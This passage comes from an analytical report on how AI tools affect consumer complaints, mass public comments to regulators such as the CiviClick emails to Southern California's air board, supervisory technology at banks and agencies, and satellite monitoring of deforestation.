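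A misdirected complaint can also waste the sender's time. Haines reports in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* that the Welsh public services ombudsman received a record 3,500 complaints in a year, 10% more than before, and had to queue new cases. The ombudsman's staff told a committee of the Welsh parliament that AI tools had misinformed people about her powers. Some people had complained to her office before raising the matter with the public body concerned.

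### Complaints about banks and credit reports

The best evidence that AI-written complaints succeed more often comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees consumer finance. A customer who thinks a bank has overcharged her can complain through the bureau's website. The bureau forwards the complaint to the bank, which has to respond but decides for itself whether to refund her or offer another remedy.

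*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in 687,241 complaints came from AI. The share rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. It was higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%). Areas where fewer people had degrees also had a slightly higher share, so the tools were reaching people who might otherwise have struggled to write a formal complaint.

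Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied how companies responded to complaints. Their stricter test classed 9.8% of complaints as AI-written by March 2024. Companies gave some form of relief for 49.3% of these complaints, compared with 39.9% of those that people had probably written themselves.

People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues also used a statistical method that relies on differences between neighbourhoods. People were more likely to use AI where more homes had internet access and where more residents spoke a language other than English at home. Before ChatGPT, neither characteristic predicted whether a company would give relief. If they affected companies' responses after ChatGPT only by making AI use more common, then AI raised the chance of relief by about 6.9 percentage points. The people who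 used AI also seem to have been people who would have been less likely than others to get relief without it.

The estimate would be wrong if something else had changed in those neighbourhoods at the same time. But three experiments with 1,010 people support it. Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite real complaints to make them clearer or more professional without changing the facts, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. The edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher in two experiments and 0.17 points higher in the third, in which the edited and unedited complaints were equally long.

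Presentation may matter more in complaints against banks than in court, because a bank can make a small refund without deciding who is legally right, while a judge has to decide whether the facts support a legal claim. The result may therefore not apply to appeals against health insurers, who can insist on medical evidence and often have much more money at stake.

Part of the benefit may also disappear as more people use AI. If a bank pays out on the complaints that look most professional, a well-written complaint may win money that would otherwise have gone to a clumsy one. Once every complaint looks professional, the bank might ignore presentation or give smaller refunds. The data end when fewer than one complaint in ten was clearly AI-written, and Shin and colleagues could not observe how companies adapted.

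Complaints grew much faster than AI use can explain. The bureau received about 1.3 million in 2022 and about 3.2 million in 2024, most of them about credit reports. If AI helped with 18% of the 2024 complaints, that would be fewer than 600,000, or less than a third of the increase even if none of them would have been sent without AI. Companies that file disputes on behalf of people with poor credit records may explain some of the rest.

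The bureau became weaker as complaints multiplied. In 2025 its new leadership dropped many of its lawsuits against financial companies and tried to dismiss about 90% of its roughly 1,700 staff, which a staff union fought in court. Congress also cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half. A bank that no longer fears an investigation has less reason to refund a customer, even if her complaint is well written. Shin and colleagues' data stop in March 2024, so they can't show whether banks became less generous, but comparing relief before and after 2025 would be a good test of how much of the customers' leverage came from the bureau.

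### New barriers to making a claim

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They added barriers in 17% of all the cases, redesigned a service slightly in 15% and introduced AI tools of their own in 25%. Other responses included advice on how to use AI.

Some responses to AI-written requests and complaints could help both officials and the public. The ICO advises authorities to treat an AI-drafted information request like any other and to help the person clarify it, although they may refuse repeated, nearly identical requests. British authorities are also considering template forms and word limits, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* adds that some ombudsmen already limit the length of complaints. A short form with clear questions would save officials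 time and might help people who write badly, but a strict limit could hurt someone whose case is complicated.

Fees are usually the quickest response to a flood of AI-written submissions. An office that already takes payments can raise its charges within weeks, whereas training staff takes months and redesigning a service can take years and may need a new law. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for information requests, citing a wave of AI-written ones. Schmitz and colleagues expect barriers like fees to stop most floods, so they urge governments to prepare alternatives early. With secure digital identities, for example, an office could limit how many requests each person makes instead of charging everyone.

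Fees hurt poorer people most because they require money instead of effort. Suppose two workers each have an even chance of winning £1,000 in unpaid wages. Paying a £200 fee is worthwhile for both, but one has savings and the other is behind with her rent. AI can write the second worker's claim, but she still has to find the £200. A fee waiver would help her, but applying for it is another administrative burden.

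In 2013 the UK government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunal claims, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded did not rise, so the fees had not kept out only weak claims. The trade union UNISON challenged the fees and lost in the lower courts, but in 2017 the Supreme Court struck them down because they prevented people from getting justice.

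## Cases of mass-generated comments to regulators

A tribunal decides each claim separately, but a regulator that consults the public about a new rule may receive thousands of letters about one decision. Officials often treat the number of letters as a rough measure of public feeling. With AI, letters take almost no effort to write, so the number is now a less reliable measure. This could hurt campaigns that rely mainly on having many supporters.

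### Why a letter used to carry information

Writing to a regulator used to take an evening, because a person had to hear about the proposal, work out what it meant, find the address and compose a letter. Few people did this for a rule they hardly cared about, so a large number of letters was a sign that many people felt strongly. Elected officials could also take it as a warning that they might lose votes. Economists call this kind of act a costly signal, because the effort makes it hard to fake.

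Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that opposition to a rule is broad. If it is, there is a 50% chance that 20,000 emails will arrive. If only a few companies object, the chance is 1%, because they would struggle to find 20,000 people willing to write. When the emails arrive, Bayes' rule gives the official's new belief:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98

If AI makes email campaigns so easy that the two chances become 90% and 60%, the same emails raise the official's belief only to 60%.

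| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 20,000 emails if opposition is broad | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of 20,000 emails if it is narrow | 1% | 60% |
| Belief in broad opposition if they arrive | 98% | 60% |
| Belief in broad opposition if they don't | 34% | 20% |

The last row shows why campaigners may feel they have to use these tools. Once officials expect many emails on every issue, a group that sends none looks weaker than it would have before.

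An official who hasn't noticed the change will be 98% sure when they should be only 60% sure, which helps whoever sends the emails. Once officials notice, they will discount all mass emails, including those from 20,000 people who really are angry. A gas company can still send lobbyists and commission studies, but a tenants' group may have little to show except how many people support it.

### Fake comments before chatbots

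Long before ChatGPT, campaign websites made commenting easier by letting supporters send a ready-made letter with a few clicks. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments published on regulations.gov, the website where most US federal agencies consult the public. The average rose from about 46,000 comments a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025. Most of the comments were on a small number of controversial rules.

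The most notorious case was in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The commission received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many using the names of real people without their consent. The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. A 19-year-old student submitted about 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

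A Stanford study of public comments on the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules found that nearly all the comments that were not form letters opposed repeal. The commission repealed the rules anyway and said it had considered the substance of the comments, not their number. So the fake comments may not have changed the decision, but they made it easier to dismiss the genuine ones.

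Three years later, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether politicians could recognise AI-written letters by sending about 32,000 emails to roughly 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the AI's emails almost as often as to the students', with reply rates less than two percentage points apart. Replying takes little commitment, and the experiment did not test whether the emails changed any votes.

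### The emails to Southern California's air regulator

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on two home heating rules that set sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters, rising from 30% of sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036. The targets were not mandatory, but manufacturers would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas model they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. It also estimated that an electric heat pump would cost $2,000 more to install than a gas water heater, which gave many residents a reason to object.

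According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, which owns the Southern California Gas Company, but he did not tell the newspaper who paid for the emails.

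The district's staff became suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the emails and three said they knew nothing about them.

Campaigners have emphasised the denials by three of the five respondents. Mary Nichols, a former head of California's state air regulator, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that a majority of respondents had denied sending the comments. That is true, but even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, since people who discover that someone has used their name may be more likely to reply.

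CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested the three might have forgotten. He said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about one in 25 would have had to agree to send an email, which is possible without forgery. He refused to explain how the company had found these people or produced the messages, citing confidentiality agreements.

After the newspaper published its story, Clevinger also said that AI had not written the letters. CiviClick does sell a service that can do this. Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* describes a message generator that varies the wording automatically, so that officials don't receive thousands of identical letters. But nobody has shown that Klink's campaign used it, so the best-known case of AI astroturfing (making an organised campaign look like spontaneous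 public opinion) may have involved little AI.

### Whether the emails changed the vote

The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, so a majority for the rules would have required two members to switch sides. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference". Both had reasons to say so, since the board had rejected two years of the staff's work and Klink sells campaigns.

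Board members had other reasons to vote no. The day before the vote, the US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board adopted the rules, and LAist reports that some members cited the threat as one of their reasons. Almost 40 local governments had opposed the proposal. CalMatters (2025) reports more than 30,000 written comments, so roughly a third came from outside Klink's campaign. All six members from Orange County and the Inland Empire voted no, while most members from Los Angeles voted yes. If every member got the same emails, the emails don't explain this split, though they may have mattered more to members whose voters already disliked the rules. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) reports that one of the six, Carlos Rodriguez, said some of his constituents were ready to run him out of town.

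Officials can misjudge public opinion without any forged emails. The Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* credits the ruling to more than 250 people who "spoke out against" the rules. But GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that about 250 people took part in the hearing in total, and that many of them supported the rules.

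The emails may have reinforced opposition that was already strong, but there is no good evidence that the rules would have passed without them.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

A much smaller campaign targeted the air regulator in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of a business group called the Bay Area Council, used the Speak4 platform to send at least 85 emails against clean-air rules. Ten of the supposed senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the emails. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay to a rule phasing out gas water heaters.

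*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) found that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 between April and June 2026. But Takemura dates the emails to 2025, before these payments, and the Council did not tell Green what the money was for. Someone could also forge 85 emails in a day without AI.

In North Carolina, a similar campaign seems to have backfired. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that the seven commissioners of Forsyth County received between 1,000 and 1,500 emails through CiviClick supporting a gas pipeline. Two commissioners wrote back to some of the senders, who had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. The pipeline company, Williams, insisted that residents had sent the messages themselves, but its representative told the board that people had agreed to support energy infrastructure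 "on a holistic basis". The board of four Republicans and three Democrats then voted unanimously to raise safety and environmental concerns about the project. Its resolution does not bind the federal commission that approves pipelines.

The commissioners found out by replying to a few emails, which any official can do. Getting past this check takes either real supporters or fake ones who answer. AI could answer as the fake supporters, at least by email.

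### AI in federal rulemaking

An elected board can consider how many emails it receives, but federal agencies have different duties. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make or repeal a rule must usually publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and explain its decision. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, point out that the Act does not require agencies to consider the number of comments. But a court can throw out a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem.

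This gives one good comment more legal force than a million that only say yes or no. For example, a group of asthma patients could use AI to check an agency's calculations and find that it had left out the cost of hospital visits. If the agency doesn't respond, the group can use the omission to challenge the rule in court, though it still needs a lawyer and the legal right to sue. A chemical company can do the same with its own scientists and unpublished data. Even so, checking an agency's work is a more promising use of AI for a small group than sending more emails.

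Agencies now use AI to read the comments too. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments by topic and sentiment. This is reasonable if staff then read the arguments. But suppose an engineer writes, "I support this rule, but the brake test on page 40 uses the wrong speed." Software that only sorts opinions would file this as support, and the department might miss the reported error.

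The Department of Transportation also plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, cites a ProPublica report in which the department's top lawyer said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," the lawyer said. "We're flooding the zone." If an agency can produce ten proposals in the time one used to take, a charity with two policy staff will struggle to scrutinise them all, even if it uses AI too. Hasty drafts may also contain more mistakes for the charity to challenge in court. Ascher thinks challengers could argue that an agency acts unlawfully if it merely proofreads what AI has written, but courts have yet to test this argument.

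### The comment counter on regulations.gov

Anyone could also inflate the number of comments without writing more. Until September 2026, a person who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). By the next day, the proposal's total had risen from 310 to more than a million.

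Journalists had been relying on these totals. They reported about 500,000 comments on a proposal to change the rules for federal grants, but the agency had published fewer than 165,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September and relabelled the total six days later, but did not correct the old totals. A maintenance order for one Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four published. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anybody inflated that figure, and in most of the 300 proposals they sampled, the numbers of comments received and published roughly matched. Some gaps have innocent explanations. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, may publish one copy of a form letter that thousands of people sent.

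### Remedies and whom they favour

After the emails about gas heaters, the Southern California regulator began considering a secure website for comments. Identity checks on such a site would make forgery harder and restore some of the comments' value as evidence of public opinion. If 20,000 verified emails were six times as likely under broad opposition as under narrow opposition, they would raise an official's belief that opposition was broad from 50% to 86%. A union with real members would benefit, as would any company that can afford to find and persuade real customers. Checks would also deter people with reasons not to give their names, such as immigrants without papers or employees who want to criticise their employer.

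A California law signed on 30 September 2026 also makes it illegal to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the Southern California letters, this ban might not have covered them even if the names were forged, though other laws might have. People may still use AI for their own comments, which the California State Assembly noted can help people with disabilities take part. But they may do so only in a volume reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by one person. A volunteer who used AI to comment on every proposal in the state might exceed that limit, while a trade association could hire 20 people to write the same comments.

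Regulators could instead survey a random sample of residents. A survey of 1,000 people would estimate the share who oppose a rule to within about three percentage points, and mass emails could not change the result. Surveys favour the unorganised majority, who rarely write to regulators. They do less for a small group with a lot at stake, because people who live next to a refinery might make up three of the 1,000. Whoever writes the questions can also influence the answers. "Should the state ban gas heaters?" would probably get a different response from "Should manufacturers pay a fee on gas heaters?", and the Southern California rules would only have imposed the fee. A citizens' assembly gives people more time to understand the question, but costs more.

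The third option is to ignore the number of comments and judge their arguments, as agencies are already supposed to do under federal law. Mass comments would then achieve little unless they made thousands of different arguments, which AI may soon make easy to produce. An industry that wanted to delay a rule could submit them all and sue over any that the agency failed to answer. Judging arguments also favours people with expertise, and AI now provides some expertise to groups that could never afford it. But a pensioner who writes that she can't afford a new heater has no technical argument to make, and her letter used to carry weight because thousands of others had written too.

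## Studies of supervisory technology at regulators

Supervisory technology, or suptech, means the data and AI tools that regulators use to oversee firms. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces, but Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) notes that OSHA can visit fewer than 1% of them, even with help from state agencies. A tool that helps a regulator decide where to look could change what firms do, because a regulator, unlike most tenants and campaign groups, usually has the legal power to punish.

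### What the tools do

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and has built more than a dozen supervisory technology tools. Hoppe (2025), in *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*, describes several. During an inspection, a bank sends the inspectors many documents, often in its own language. A tool called Athena translates them into English. The inspectors then select the relevant documents and give Athena a list of questions, such as whether the bank's board ever discussed rising defaults on property loans. Generative AI answers each question and cites its sources, so an inspector can check the answer.

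The ECB's Heimdall tool reads the questionnaires that banks submit about proposed board members and flags possible problems. Hoppe credits it with helping to cut the processing time from 109 days in 2023 to 97 days in 2024. The faster processing mostly benefits the banks, which learn sooner whether they can make the appointment. It is not evidence that the ECB now turns down more unsuitable candidates.

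Another ECB tool, OSICredit, helps inspectors decide which loans to check. A bank with millions of mortgages submits data on all of them, and machine learning picks out the files that look most worth reading.

Securities regulators use software to search trading records for insider trading, in which people trade on confidential news. One method is to look for people who repeatedly buy shares just before good announcements, because hardly anyone could do this eight times by luck. In July 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged nine people in three insider-trading cases that began with its staff's analysis of trading data.

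Most of the leads such software produces may be wrong. Suppose 100 of a million traders have inside information, and the software flags 90% of them but also 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 guilty traders and about 1,000 innocent ones, so roughly one lead in 12 is correct. That is far better than choosing traders at random, but investigators still have to check about 1,090 people.

### How many regulators use them

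The broadest survey comes from a research group at the University of Cambridge. According to Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter*, 139 financial authorities in 100 countries took part in 2024, and the group counted 171 authorities in 107 countries using at least one supervisory technology tool. Authorities in rich countries were more likely to use one, but Starling Insights' *The State of SupTech 2024* (2025) reports that their lead over authorities in emerging economies shrank from 25 percentage points to 14 within a year.

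Much of this technology is fairly ordinary data analysis. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024), a summary published before the full results, found that only 19% of authorities used generative AI, up from 8% in 2023. IOSCO (2026), the international body of securities regulators, found that its members relied mostly on "mid-level technologies", transaction data and traditional fraud tools. But it surveyed them in early 2025, and regulators have moved quickly since. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three-quarters of supervisors used AI, up from 24% a year earlier, most commonly to summarise documents. Only 35 institutions answered, and they may not be the same ones as before.

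The main obstacles in the Cambridge survey were a shortage of data analysis skills, reported by 63% of authorities, and a lack of funds, reported by 51%. Almost a third had no dedicated budget for these tools. Procurement rules also slow purchases, and 44% of authorities named them as an obstacle. That share was higher in rich countries (58%) than in emerging economies (39%). About half of the authorities had trouble getting data held by other agencies.

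Around 80% of the authorities said the tools had improved their detection of risks and their decisions. But they were judging projects they had paid for, and a supervisor may feel better informed even if banks behave as before. Researchers would have to study the banks' behavior directly to learn whether it changed.

### What Brazilian banks did after a warning

Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, did this with confidential data from Brazil's central bank, where Van Doornik works. Since the end of 2010 the central bank has run software that watches lenders continuously and makes three kinds of comparison:

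- It compares a lender with its own past. For example, its capital may have fallen sharply in a few months while remaining above the legal minimum.
- It compares the lender with similar ones. Its profits may have dropped while those of its neighbours held steady.
- It checks whether the lender's figures agree with each other. The deposits at a bank's branches should add up to the total that the parent bank reports.

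When the software detects a possible problem, it alerts an analyst, who describes the concern to a team of supervisors. The supervisors then contact the lender, sometimes by visiting and sometimes only by email. They announce nothing publicly and impose no penalty at this stage.

Of the 1,285 lenders in the study, 204 received at least one such contact between 2010 and 2022. Degryse and colleagues compared changes at these lenders afterwards with changes at the others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all lenders alike, such as a recession.

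After a query from the supervisor, lenders reported about 20% more problem loans and set aside about 20% more to cover losses. Most of the newly reported loans had probably been bad already. The lenders also lowered the credit ratings of their riskiest borrowers, bringing them closer to the ratings other banks gave the same firms. So the lenders had been understating their risks, and the query led them to report those risks more honestly.

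The lenders that supervisors had contacted also became more careful. They did not lend less overall, but they cut credit by 3–5% to firms that were behind on their payments, charged those firms more and gave them less time to repay. Those firms then employed about 1% fewer people. Lenders that supervisors had not contacted reported 12% more problem loans if they operated in the same municipality as a contacted lender, apparently because bankers talk to one another.

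The study is good evidence that software-prompted supervision changes conduct, but the supervisors may have contributed more than the software. Most of the effect came from contacts handled by experienced supervisors, and it faded after 15 to 18 months. Physical inspections had much larger effects. Degryse and colleagues cite two studies in which inspected banks cut credit to unproductive borrowers by 20% and 60%. But an inspection costs far more than an email, so the software may still be better value.

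The software did not choose lenders at random, so it may have picked lenders in trouble that might have admitted their bad loans anyway. Degryse and colleagues found no sign that the contacted lenders had been diverging from the others beforehand, and got similar results when they compared them only with lenders of similar size and health. These checks weaken the objection but can't rule out that a lender's troubles had just begun when the alert came.

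The lenders changed without being fined, but they knew the central bank could inspect and punish them. An email from a consumer group with the same software and figures would probably have achieved much less.

### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

OSHA's records allow a cleaner test, because one of its programmes randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. A typical workplace in the programme would therefore have had about 27 serious injuries in those five years without an inspection, and about 24 with one.

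They then used machine learning to estimate which workplaces OSHA should have inspected instead, ranking them either by expected injuries or by the number of injuries an inspection would prevent. Suppose a sawmill will have 40 injuries and an inspection would prevent one of them, while a warehouse will have 25 and an inspection would prevent five. The sawmill ranks higher under the first method but lower under the second. Ranking by injuries prevented could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA did, with the same number of inspections. Ranking by expected injuries did nearly as well, which suggests that cases like the sawmill are unusual. It is also easier for an agency to do, because it doesn't require an experiment to measure what inspections achieve.

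For a small agency, this is a large gain. If 1,000 inspections prevent 2,400 injuries, better targeting could prevent up to another 2,400 without new inspectors. But the figure comes from applying the method to past records, and employers might change their behavior once it is in use. OSHA relies on injury reports from employers, so a firm that wants to avoid a visit can report fewer injuries. A firm that learns the software ranks it as safe may also stop worrying about inspectors.

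OSHA does not seem to have adopted the method. According to ISHN's *OSHA Updates Inspection Program For Workplaces With Highest Injury, Illness Rates* (2025), its main programme of planned inspections outside construction still selects workplaces by the injury rates employers report. A workshop where 3 of 20 people were hurt has a higher rate than a warehouse where 80 of 1,000 were hurt, though the warehouse had far more injuries and the workshop may just have had a bad year. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article by the same researchers, recommends machine learning partly because Congress is unlikely to give agencies much more money. The advice is sensible, but even perfect targeting would leave more than 99% of workplaces uninspected.

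### What firms spend on compliance

Firms have tools and staff of their own. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much US firms pay employees to comply with government rules. Their method, described in NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*, rates how closely each of 19,636 work tasks in an official database is related to regulation, then combines these ratings with data on how many people do each job and what they earn. Compliance took between 1.3% and 3.3% of the average firm's wage bill. The total for 2014 was $79 billion on a narrow definition and $239 billion on a broad one.

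The threefold range shows how hard it is to say where compliance begins. A factory's safety manager spends part of the day on OSHA's rules and part on work that a careful factory would do anyway. The estimate also excludes outside lawyers and accountants, though industry surveys suggest that they account for only 3–9% of compliance costs, according to the Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. Other researchers get very different totals. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* cites one estimate of $700 billion a year and a government estimate closer to $300 billion.

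Dividing such a figure by a regulator's budget exaggerates how far firms outspend it, because much of the money pays for work that serves the regulator. The ECB's software can search millions of mortgages because banks' staff have gathered the data, checked it and put it in the required format. Other compliance staff correct problems before any inspector arrives, which is what the regulator wants. Only some of the money pays for defence, such as lawyers who contest a finding or advisers who look for the mildest reading of a rule.

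Suppose a bank has 100 compliance staff and its regulator assigns 10 people to the bank. Of the 100, 60 prepare reports, 25 fix problems and 15 contest the regulator's findings. The bank's compliance staff outnumber the regulator's by ten to one, but only 15 of them are working against the regulator. Then AI lets 30 people prepare the reports that used to take 60. If the bank dismisses the other 30, the ratio falls to seven to one, although the regulator learns as much as before. If the bank moves them to contesting findings instead, the ratio stays at ten to one, but the number working against the regulator rises from 15 to 45.

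The two kinds of spending also overlap. A bank that fears a fine for missing a money launderer may report every slightly odd payment, which protects the bank but leaves the authorities with many useless reports. The European Banking Authority, which writes the EU's reporting standards, estimated in 2021 that simpler requirements could cut small banks' reporting costs by 15–24%. Some of the work banks do for their regulators therefore seems to be of little use to either side.

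In an earlier version of the study, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) tried to separate the cost of the rules from the cost of their enforcement. That is closer to the comparison a regulator needs, but it does not separate cooperation from resistance. They also found that compliance takes up the largest share of wages at workplaces with around 500 employees and a smaller share at bigger ones. The very large firms that regulators most need to watch may therefore find compliance relatively cheap.

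Firms' spending on AI is even harder to compare with supervisors' spending, because most of it has nothing to do with regulation. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said in 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI. The ECB spent less than €700 million on all its banking supervision in 2024, though national supervisors also spend money on supervising the same banks. Using AI to approve loans doesn't in itself make a bank better at hiding bad ones, but it gives supervisors more to understand. *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), iason's summary of an ECB official's speech, says that over 85% of the large banks the ECB supervises now use AI. If a bank changes its lending software every month and the supervisor examines it once a year, the supervisor may fall behind even with excellent tools.

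### Audits of large partnerships

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), shows what can happen when an agency gets software but loses staff. Hedge funds, property investors and law firms are often partnerships. A partnership generally pays no income tax itself but passes its profits to its partners. Some of those partners may also be partnerships, so an auditor may have to trace the money through many layers. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the IRS was auditing fewer than 0.5% of large partnerships and that more than 80% of those audits led to no change in the tax return. Either large partnerships rarely misreported their taxes, or the IRS was auditing the wrong ones or checking the wrong things.

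In September 2023 the IRS announced that it would use AI to help choose 75 of the largest partnerships for audit, with assets averaging more than $10 billion each. It could afford to because Congress had approved about $80 billion for it over ten years in 2022. Congress has since taken back much of that money, and in the first half of 2025 the IRS lost about a quarter of its staff, including about a quarter of the revenue agents who carry out its most complicated audits.

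Better selection could in principle make up for a loss of this size. If 100 audits a year used to find 20 faulty returns, and AI doubles the share of audits that find something, then 75 audits will find 30. The IRS could lose half of its audits and still find as many faulty returns as before. But this assumes that the remaining agents can finish the harder cases. Auditing a partnership with hundreds of layers takes a specialist years, and a specialist who leaves halfway takes much of the knowledge of the case with them. The Brazilian result, in which experienced supervisors accounted for most of the effect, suggests that an agency can lose more capacity than the drop in its headcount implies.

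Software also can't help an agency with a case that its leaders don't want to bring. In January 2025 the IRS issued a rule requiring partnerships to disclose certain deals between related partners that it suspected were mainly meant to avoid tax. In April, under a new administration, it announced that it would remove the rule. Businesses had complained that the rule covered many ordinary transactions, which may be a good reason to remove it. But if partnerships don't have to report these deals, an algorithm can't flag them. The new leadership of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also dropped lawsuits that the staff had already prepared.

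### How far a small budget can go

A regulator doesn't have to match what firms spend, because it can make them do the work. According to Ara's *The ECB demands of European banks a plan to protect themselves* (2026), the head of the ECB's supervisory board wrote in July 2026 to the chief executives of the euro area's most significant banks about the cybersecurity threat from advanced AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos. She told them to submit detailed plans for dealing with it by 31 October. The letter took the ECB little work, but it will have occupied security staff at every large bank for weeks. A union could not have counted on a reply to the same letter, because it has no supervisory power over banks.

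Publicity can also multiply the effect of a fine. In a 2020 study, Matthew Johnson examined OSHA's press releases about employers with large penalties and found that other workplaces nearby then complied better with the rules. He calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

The reply is right about regulators with strong legal powers and leaders who use them, because better detection then deters firms. Automation does not weaken these powers the way it weakens a strike, because they come from law. It could still weaken them indirectly, because legislators decide whether a regulator keeps its powers and staff, and voters and companies both put pressure on legislators.

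A more immediate weakness is that these tools depend on data, most of which comes from the supervised firms themselves. In the IOSCO survey, regulators named access to data as what makes the tools possible, and XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI’s appetite for good data* (2026) reports that almost 60% of the smaller regulators did so. The Brazilian software can detect inconsistencies in a bank's figures, but a bank that falsified them consistently might pass. AI could make consistent falsification easier.

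From 2009, Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Better analysis of the official test results would not have revealed this. A few researchers at West Virginia University, with a small grant, put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit. The company blamed technical problems for over a year, then admitted cheating in September 2015 after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale. The scandal has since cost it more than €30 billion.

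## Field studies of satellite monitoring of environmental harm

To catch Volkswagen, the West Virginia researchers had to collect data that the company could not control. Satellites collect such data on forests, gas fields and fishing grounds. Many of the images are free, so a village or a charity can watch a logger or an oil company without asking permission. Researchers can also use the images to measure the harm itself, such as hectares of forest lost, and so test whether an alert affected it.

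### From satellite image to alert

Brazil's alert system, DETER, began in 2004. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) describes how it worked. A satellite photographed the whole Brazilian Amazon every day. Software classified each part of the image as vegetated or not, then compared it with an earlier image of the same place. Where vegetation had disappeared, the system issued an alert with the coordinates, and officers from Ibama, the federal environmental police, could inspect the site.

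Each pixel in DETER's images was 250 metres wide and covered 6.25 hectares. A one-hectare clearing would change only 16% of a pixel, so the software would probably miss it. GLAD, which the University of Maryland launched in 2016 to cover the tropics, has pixels about 30 metres wide, and the same clearing would fill about 11 of them. But GLAD can issue alerts at most every eight days, and only if the sky is clear (Hamilton 2021, *Subscriptions to satellite alerts linked to decreased deforestation in Africa*). If one pass in four is clear, the average wait for a usable image is 32 days. Some newer systems use radar, which works through cloud.

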